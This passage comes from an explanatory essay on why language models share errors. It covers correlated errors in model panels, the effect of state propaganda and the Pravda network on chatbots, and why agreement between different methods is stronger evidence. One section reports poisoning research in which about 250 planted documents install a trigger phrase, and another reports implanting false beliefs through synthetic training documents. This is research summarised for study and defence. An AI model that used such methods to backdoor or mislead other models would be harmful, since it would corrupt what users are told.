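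The second experiment also produced an exception to the main result. The false rule with a single constant changed only the first multiplication in a solution, by a fixed amount, and left the remaining steps correct. Although this rule was perfectly consistent, the correct solution had a share of 56% against it in the largest models and 63% in the smallest. Consistency alone therefore can't explain why a false rule competes with the truth. Krestnikov has no explanation for the exception.

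These are small models trained on artificial text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. An experiment with real text changed every "France" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and again found no preference for the truth. But a swap made everywhere contradicts nothing else in the text, much like the mirror-image world in which every true claim becomes false. Most real misconceptions are less consistent, and a conflict with other facts in the text, such as the size of the emperor's armour, might give a model some evidence against them. So the experiment probably best represents a consistent, isolated error, which a careful court could plant.

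### Models trained only on old text

The mistaken consensus of a past era would be a more realistic test, because most of the period's writing supports it. Several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest of these models when it was released. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, and trained a second model with the same design on modern text from the web.

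These models reproduce the outlook of their period, at least partly. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's output calls a second world war unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted the smaller of two models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", it produced the period's hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model imitated a demographic report, with invented and contradictory figures. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to an ordinary birth notice. These are only a few samples, but they suggest that the prejudice appears when a prompt raises the subject.

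None of this shows how often such a model repeats an error that experts of the time shared. Doubting a future war is a poor forecast, which is different from a false belief about the world as it was in 1930. The formal tests have mostly measured other things. For example, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,344 historical events for *A Language Model from 1913* to test their model's knowledge and whether it stops in 1913. A direct test would give both talkie and its modern twin a mix of questions, some that most experts of the period got wrong and others that they got right.

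Even then, a correct answer might come from modern text that got into the training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, though its makers tried to filter out later writing. They also used Claude, a current model, to judge Talkie's answers during later training, which Levine and colleagues say inevitably makes its behaviour less true to the period. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, cites work by the historian Benjamin Breen showing that a model trained on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily have a coherent point of view.

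*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* documents an attempt to move a model trained on text from before 1900 beyond the physics of its period. The project showed the model experimental results that this physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay, then used further training to reward it for working out why the old theories failed. The model reached a score of 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation. But the project told the model which observations mattered and that something was wrong with the theory, so the result doesn't show that the model would have doubted the theory after reading only the period's books.

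### Do several models count as several witnesses?

If one model absorbs a shared error from its training text, asking other models can help catch it only when they err on different questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes under the formula for the effective number of sources. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On the 319 pairs where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Two other sets of questions gave 2.3 and 2.5 effective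 votes.

Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the pair with the most correlated errors, at 0.60, was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More complex ways of counting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy, just as other voting rules had failed in earlier polls of models.

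Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people provide four to six effective votes on these questions, about twice as many as the models. The human figure may be too high, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of a group of 100 people had said. A mistake that most of them made would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had legal experts settle the correct answers instead. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

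The 87% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%, and two models picking at random among the three wrong options would average 67%. Manrique and colleagues also conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time, so that figure is no evidence of collective knowledge. The vote is better evidence of shared errors. The average model was right 75% of the time, and 15 independent models with that accuracy would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

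Some of these shared errors came from the questions. Two of the hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the models hadn't been given, another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, and one contained an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Several models can get such questions wrong without sharing a misconception about Colombian law.

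### Asking the same model many times

Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too large is off by 2.

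They divided each error into a systematic part, which is the model's average error on that question, and a random part that varies between answers. The systematic part made up about 91% of the error variance in a typical model. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74–79% if the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth. Thirty answers from one model were as informative as 1.1 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models would be as informative as about 1.65.

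All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their estimates towards about a million. This common habit explains only about 17% of the systematic part, though. Most of the rest was specific to the question, and different models still tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Similar training text could cause this, but so could the wording of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. (An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers, too few to account for most of it.)

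Letting the models discuss their answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. After two rounds of revision in teams of five, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the average error on each question barely changed. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so larger models that reason at length may do better.

### Similarity and capability

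The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Kohli reports that on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite that study and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that more capable models have more strongly correlated errors. If so, a panel of better models would be more accurate, but its agreement would be less informative about the mistakes that remain.

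A less worrying explanation for part of this is that strong models get the easy questions right, so the questions they still miss are more likely to be flawed or to depend on missing information. Any two strong models will therefore miss many of the same ones.

Manrique and colleagues found that models with similar scores gave similar answers, regardless of who made the models. This is weaker evidence, because their comparison counted correct answers as well as wrong ones. Their two best models were right on 90.5% and 86.9% of the questions, so they had to agree on at least 77% even if they never made the same mistake.

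### When a mixture of models helps

Much of the disagreement over whether diverse panels help comes from comparing them with different baselines. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, the best judge 71.8%, and the average judge 67.5%. In the Colombian study, the vote scored six points below the best model and almost ten above the average model, and it beat 11 of the 15 models individually. Verga and colleagues (2024), whose work Kohli discusses, found that panels of smaller and more varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets.

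A panel is a sensible choice for somebody who has no checked answers and so doesn't know which model is best. Once they have enough checked answers to identify the best model, they may do better by using it alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern with estimates. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging repeated answers from each model separately, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team made up only of the most accurate model.

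Disagreement between models can also show which answers to check. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models play survey respondents from 12 countries and compared their answers to 60 questions with those of real people. When the models estimated the difference between two countries, they disagreed more on a bad estimate than on a good one 87% of the time. For estimates about a single country, this fell to 71%. An error that all the models share, and make equally for both countries, cancels out when one country's figure is subtracted from the other's. The error remains in a single country's figure, and disagreement between the models does not reveal it.

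About 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. For each question, Zerhoudi used real survey answers from seven of the countries to estimate part of this common error, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error in those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The models still disagreed with one another exactly as much, because the correction changed all their estimates for a given question by the same amount.

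## How much do propaganda and planted text change language models?

Models trained on similar text tend to share errors, so anyone who controls enough of that text might be able to give many models the same error. A government that controls its country's press already produces some of the text used to train models, whether or not it intends to influence them. Others may attempt data poisoning, which means placing text in a training corpus to change what a model learns.

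### State media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of the first kind of influence. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers print. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on such scripts and 199,000 articles from an official study app, which they called state-coordinated media.

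The first study searched for the same wording in an open training corpus. Of its 189 million Chinese documents, 1.64% overlapped substantially with at least one of the articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of the matching documents in the corpus.

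Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. But that compares wording copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12.

The second study looked for traces of this text in commercial models, whose training data are secret. The researchers gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases almost exactly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, but this doesn't show that they affect the models' other answers.

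Only the third study changed a model's training data. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese text, and trained it further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's answers, where 50% would mean no difference. Unscripted articles from the state-controlled press and general Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

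This is causal evidence, but it may overstate the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to offset the propaganda. The propaganda also came late in training, and later text tends to influence a model more.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. On questions about China, they picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75% of the time, compared with 53% on other subjects. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for the larger GPT-4o. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked.

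The fourth and fifth studies are also experiments, but they varied the language of the question rather than the training text. They show that asking in Chinese causes more favourable answers about China. They can't show that propaganda is the reason, because people writing in Chinese might describe China more warmly than people writing in English even without propaganda.

The sixth study is correlational and covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the country and its leaders, relative to their answers in English. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't just that some languages produce more favourable answers about everything. But governments that plant favourable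 stories usually censor critical ones too, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

Waight and colleagues have since repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with current models. The newer models complete the state-media phrases much more often than the older ones. Every model still gives more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers across countries is −0.89. The third study's causal evidence still comes only from small open models.

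A model's intended audience doesn't reliably predict how well it resists propaganda. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open models adapted for different post-Soviet languages. When prompted in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model resisted it most. The researchers considered the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the prompt format more important than the intended audience.

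A favourable answer can also be true. A model could describe China's economic growth and leave out its political prisoners, much as the tobacco industry drew attention to a true finding about asbestos. The question about autocracy comes closer to testing what a model treats as fact, but these studies mainly measured which of two answers reflected better on a country or its leaders. They are therefore better evidence of a shared bias than of a shared false belief.

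### The Pravda network

The dispute over the Pravda network is about specific false claims. The network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and other sources, and it published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads the sites (one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month), which is partly why researchers suspect the network is aimed at AI.

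The network's claims can reach a chatbot's answers through the text its model learned from or through the web searches it runs to answer a question. A company can block a site from its chatbot's searches, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Answers that repeated a claim but urged caution counted as repeating it.

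The 34% doesn't measure the network's influence. Only 56 answers linked to its false stories, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim did not, though two of the chatbots never cite sources. The network also publishes nothing original, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claims directly from Russian state media.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited the network, and only four of those did so to support the claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for relying on obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

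The study's own 416 answers are weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because they came from only 13 questions and three of the four chatbots almost always gave the same verdict when asked again. The study also tested only chatbots from April 2025.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that closely matched the network's own stories. They argue that if the network had influenced the models broadly, its sites should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

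This is a reasonable argument against broad influence, but a data void and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation. An invented event starts as a data void because reliable outlets don't report things that haven't happened, so whoever invents it can supply all the early coverage. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets such gaps, since it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles may fill many gaps without targeting them.

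GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on these subjects. Mistral Large was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, and its answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Mistral Large repeated the claim in 71% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 in 70%, though many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in about 34% of all its answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 20%.

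GDI, which tracks disinformation, also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it, but the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but a blocklist may not help much once other sites have copied a story.

### Pravda pages in a web archive

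It is harder to test whether models learned the network's claims during training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. By November 2025 the archive held roughly 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. These are still a tiny share of its billions of pages.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, couldn't test whether a model had learned from those pages. The model it used, a large open version of Llama without chatbot training, had training data that ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. In tests on older material, the model reproduced almost word for word a Russian state media article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced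 nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

A page's presence in the archive doesn't show that a model has learned it, because developers filter the archive before using it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network by name. DFRLab predicts that the network's pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the pages are available to any developer who doesn't remove them. Even a model that can reproduce the article about laboratories may answer that the article's claims are false when a user asks about them.

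### Later audits

Figures from other audits vary widely. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that 18% of 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The share of answers citing Russian state-tied sources was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

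In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on lurid claims from a different Russian operation, a fake human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 17% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected or debunked them. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was already retired. A month later, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

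*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is the largest audit. Its system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. On questions about Kremlin narratives, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the narratives, and the rate was lower on questions from ordinary news.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers | Repeated or agreed with the claim |
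|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, with a third of prompts designed to produce misinformation | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, mostly on obscure claims | 416 | 5% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70%, often with a source or warning |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

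The choice of questions and the rules for scoring answers can inflate an estimate of the problem, whereas a small sample only makes it less precise. Yet Greene and Shapiro think earlier work overstated the problem mainly because its samples were too small. Their estimate is the most relevant for someone asking ordinary questions about the war, while GDI's is a better guide for someone asking about a village that only Russian state media have mentioned. Neither estimate shows how much of the problem comes from training and how much from web searches.

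### A small number of planted documents

A direct way to study the effect of planted text is to add it to a corpus and train models on it. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues did this with models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. About 250 planted documents were enough to affect models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The planted documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

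In this experiment, how well the poisoning worked depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison.

However, the experiment tested whether documents could plant a trigger in a model, not whether they could teach it a false claim. The poisoned models produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt and otherwise behaved normally. DFRLab cites the result as showing that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of a large model, which could easily give the impression that 250 articles would teach a model a falsehood.

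No other training text contradicts documents planted to teach a model how to respond to a rare trigger phrase, but plenty of accurate text contradicts a false claim about a well-known subject. In Krestnikov's experiments, models clearly favored a consistent false rule over the truth only when the false rule was more common, which suggests that the percentage of false text matters when other text contradicts it. A small, fixed number of documents might be enough for a subject that nobody else has written about, but Souly and colleagues didn't test that.

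### How deeply models hold implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* (2025), Stewart Slocum, Julian Minder and colleagues gave models extra training on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. To see whether the models had done more than memorise a sentence, the researchers tested whether they used the claim in related problems, such as Fermi estimates several steps removed from it. They also tested whether the models kept to the claim when someone challenged it or told them to examine their own answers. Finally, the researchers used probes to compare the models' internal activity on the false claim with their activity on genuine knowledge.

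Many of the implanted claims passed these tests and behaved much like genuine knowledge. Stating a false claim in the prompt or editing the model's parameters directly had a shallower effect.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were harder to implant. Models could learn to repeat them but tended to stop under pressure, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. This is probably because such claims conflict with so much else that a model has learned, whereas a claim that a small village was captured conflicts with almost nothing. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, most of what the model has learned about planetary orbits would be wrong.

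Like the experiment with scripted Chinese news, these results show what concentrated training can do, but not how often models would learn a false claim scattered through a web archive, particularly if other pages contradict it. They do show that a developer can learn only so much by inspecting a model after training. When even probes can't distinguish a plausible falsehood from genuine knowledge, the developer has to check the claim itself, for example by finding out whether the village was really captured.

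## Why is agreement between different methods stronger evidence?

Going to look at the village doesn't entirely remove the risk of shared error, because any single method can have a flaw that affects all its results. Scientists therefore use triangulation, which means testing one claim with several methods whose likely errors differ.

The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that molecules existed. Perrin studied microscopic resin grains, which jitter constantly when suspended in liquid (Brownian motion). He calculated Avogadro's number from how the grains thinned out with height, how far they drifted and how they rotated, then compared his results with values from unrelated phenomena such as radioactivity. In 1913 he listed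 thirteen values, all between about 6 × 10^23 and 7.5 × 10^23. The modern value is 6.02 × 10^23.

If molecules exist, all thirteen methods count the same thing and should roughly agree. If they don't, it is hard to see why the jittering of resin grains and the decay of radium should give similar numbers. Suppose each method could have given any value within a tenfold range, with values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Thirteen unrelated values would then fall this close together about once in a hundred billion times. According to *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, philosophers who cite the case seldom go beyond this argument from coincidence to explain why the agreement is strong evidence.

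The calculation overstates the evidence, because some of the thirteen methods were related. Perrin's own three depended on the size of the grains, so an error in measuring it would have pushed all three values in the same direction. Einstein noticed that Perrin's result differed from the one Max Planck had calculated from the radiation of hot bodies. He suspected that Perrin had the grain size wrong and asked him to check it.

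*Jean Perrin and the philosophers’ stories* (2020) argues that the agreement supported the methods' assumptions as well as the values they produced. This makes sense because a badly mistaken theory of radioactivity, for example, would probably have given a number far from the others.

### Two methods with a hidden flaw

Suppose a method has a 10% chance of having a flaw that makes every result positive, and is otherwise perfect. If the claim is true, the result is always positive. If the claim is false, the result is positive only when the method is flawed, so one positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1, or 10. The table shows what a second positive result adds, starting from even odds.

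| Evidence | Chance of these results if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| Two positives from the same method | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| One positive from each of two methods, both flawed 5% of the time | 5% | 20 | 95% |
| One positive from each of two methods with independent flaws | 1% | 100 | 99% |

In the third row, each method is still flawed 10% of the time, but when one is flawed, the other is also flawed half the time. The second method therefore only doubles the odds, whereas an independent one would multiply them by ten. Laboratories do share errors that would affect any method, such as a contaminated sample. If the whole 5% chance that both are flawed comes from such an error, a hundred more methods couldn't raise the ratio above 20.

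### Robustness analysis

Theorists apply similar reasoning to models in a practice called robustness analysis. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" if the models all lead to similar results.

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) uses the example of the Volterra principle, the principle that a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave more prey and fewer predators. One model might assume that prey can't hide, while another lets them hide. If both models give the same result, that result doesn't depend on assuming that prey can't hide.

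In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt used probability to argue for robustness, meaning agreement between different methods. If n methods each mislead with probability p, independently of one another, they all mislead with probability pⁿ. For three methods that each mislead 10% of the time, that is 0.1%.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models can't be independent, because his procedure requires them to share an assumption. The models may agree because of that assumption, even if it is false. For example, if every model includes only two species, their agreement can't show what happens when there is a third. In *Robustness Analysis*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg defends Levins's method against Orzack and Sober's charge that it is an attempt to confirm theories without new data and works only in unusual circumstances.

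Philosophers of economics have had much the same argument. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni hold that robustness protects economists from error by showing that a result doesn't depend on particular false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova reply that it helps economists discover hypotheses but doesn't justify them. Both sides accept that the models contain no causal knowledge beyond their substantial assumptions. So if economists are confident in a shared assumption, agreement among models can make them more confident in its consequences, but someone still has to test the assumption itself. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) say in *Robustness analysis* that the value of robustness as evidence is still contested.

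### When varied evidence confirms less

Many philosophers accept that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a claim more strongly (the variety-of-evidence thesis). Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions, which they discussed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and in a 2003 book.

In their model, a reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one ignores the truth and gives positive results at random, at some fixed rate. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time. For two positives from the same instrument, the probabilities are

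if the claim is true: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232

if the claim is false: 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032

For one positive from each of two independent instruments, they are

if the claim is true: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.1296

if the claim is false: (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.0256

The likelihood ratio is 7.25 for one instrument and about 5.1 for two. Starting from even odds, the claim is therefore 88% likely given the repeated result from one instrument, but only 84% likely given the varied evidence from two. Bovens and Hartmann's own example uses the same instruments but tests a less certain consequence of the claim, which gives 80% and 77%.

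Repeating the test with the same instrument helps here because an unreliable instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time. After two positives, the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 76%. If the two positives come from different instruments, the probability rises to only 46% for each. In the identity parades, by contrast, the hidden failure made witnesses agree, so unanimity was a reason to suspect that failure.

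The exception requires an instrument that people distrust from the start. If r is the probability that an instrument is reliable and a is the rate at which an unreliable one gives positives, repeating a test with one instrument is better only when

(1 − a) × (1 − r) > 1/2

This can't happen if the instrument is at least as likely to be reliable as not.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argues that scientists worry more about systematic error than about instruments that give random answers. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau thinks physicists would have been unimpressed if OPERA had repeated the experiment with exactly the same equipment, because any hidden bias would have affected the results again. A separate group measured neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector,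 and the official explanation of the anomaly came to be a defect in OPERA's detector.

Claveau therefore changed the model so that an unreliable source always gives the same answer, like the flawed method in the table. With the figures used above, one positive result makes the claim 69% likely, and a second from the same source adds nothing. Positive results from two independent sources still make it 84% likely. In this version, fully independent sources always provide more support than sources that share all their flaws.

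When sources share only some of their flaws, exceptions return only if each source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Greater independence makes it less likely that both sources are biased towards a positive answer, but also less likely that both are reliable. Below that threshold, the second effect can outweigh the first.

Claveau took this as a warning about very weak sources, but Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, later found exceptions with good sources too. Suppose a disease produces each of two blood markers in 33% of patients, while each appears in only 1% of people without the disease. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable, about an 8% chance of a fault that makes every test positive, and about a 17% chance of one that makes every test negative. If a person is as likely to have the disease as not, a positive test for one marker raises the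 probability to 79%. If the same laboratory repeats that test, the probability stays at 79%, but if it instead gets a positive result for the other marker, the probability falls to 67%.

The second marker weakens the case because the disease seldom produces both, while the fault always does. The probability of that fault rises from 8% to 39% after the first positive and to 67% after the second. Even with two independent sources, testing different consequences can be worse than testing the same one twice. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, two positive reports make the claim 79% likely when they concern different consequences and 85% likely when they concern the same one. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

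*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) uses a more realistic model, in which reliable sources make random errors and biased ones don't always give the same answer. Their summary, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, applies the model to bias from industry sponsorship. Suppose an unbiased research group's trials detect a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly favour a useless one 5% of the time, while a biased group's trials always favour a working drug and favour a useless one half the time. If one group in five is biased, two positive trials from the same group multiply the odds that the drug works by about 14, while one positive trial from each of two groups multiplies them by 36.

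Repeating the trial with the same group would be better only if the biased group favoured useless drugs less than 6.25% of the time, barely more often than the unbiased group does. Below that rate, the biased group's positive results would be stronger evidence than the unbiased group's. Osimani and Landes conclude that variety helps in most realistic cases, because biased sources are usually very biased.

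### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks that these debates focus too much on independence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from the pollen of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He wondered whether the movement was unique to that pollen, so he tried other plants. He then tried inorganic materials, including a powdered fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same movement.

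Brown's experiments all used a microscope and particles suspended in water, so they shared many possible flaws. Schupbach argues that they were still diverse in the way that mattered, because each new material ruled out another explanation for the particles' movement. For example, powdered stone moved too, which it should not have done if a vital force in living matter caused the movement.

In Schupbach's account, a new method helps when the favoured explanation strongly predicts a positive result and a rival that hasn't been ruled out strongly predicts a negative one. Suppose that, after the experiments with pollen, someone gives a 40% probability to invisible movements in the liquid, 50% to a vital force and 10% to everything else. Another kind of pollen should move under any of these explanations, so seeing it move doesn't change these probabilities. If powdered stone moves, that rules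 out the vital force. Assuming the other explanations also predict this movement, the probability of invisible movements rises to 40/50, or 80%. The gain is large because the eliminated rival was plausible and fitted the earlier results well.

The same reasoning explains the example of the two flawed methods. After one positive result, the main alternative explanation is that the claim is false and the method is flawed. A second positive result counts against that explanation only to the extent that a negative result would have been likely if the explanation were true. The chance of a negative result is 90% when the two methods' flaws are independent, 50% when they are partly shared, and zero when the same method is used again.

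A change of method can also count against a claim. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-like structures, which biologists named mesosomes. Researchers who prepared the samples differently didn't find mesosomes, and concluded that the original preparation had created them. Studying thousands more bacteria prepared in the original way would not have revealed the error, because the same structures would have kept appearing.

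Schupbach's account helps researchers choose their next experiment, but only if they have already thought of the rival explanation. The 10% for "everything else" remained after the test with powdered stone, and it could include a flaw nobody had imagined. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) argues that the account has limits when people apply it to models. Replacing a model's false assumptions one at a time can show that none of them alone produces the result, but it can't rule out that the result depends on an assumption every available model needs.

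### When methods disagree

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has raised a more practical problem. Different methods often give conflicting results. An argument from agreement can't help in those cases, and scientists have no agreed way to weigh, say, an animal experiment against a survey.

Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2019), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, reply using voting theory. They defend the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who was unsure which methods to trust and so used several together instead of sticking to one.

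Suppose one of three methods is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, but the researcher can't tell which is which. Picking one at random gives the right answer 70% of the time, and following the majority raises that to 79%. A researcher who knew which method was best could get 90% by using it alone, as with the panels of language models.

In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin objects that this approach makes researchers gamble when methods disagree, and recommends withholding judgement instead. In the example, all three methods agree 34% of the time, and when they do, they are right 95% of the time. When they split, the majority is right only 71% of the time. Whether to act on a split therefore depends on how harmful delay and error would be. A doctor treating an urgent case may have to accept a 71% chance of being right, while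 someone writing a textbook can wait.

### Triangulation in epidemiology

Conflicting results can also be informative if researchers know how each method is likely to go wrong. In 2016 the epidemiologists Deborah Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith recommended stating the expected direction of each method's bias in advance. They considered agreement especially convincing when the likely biases would push the results in opposite directions.

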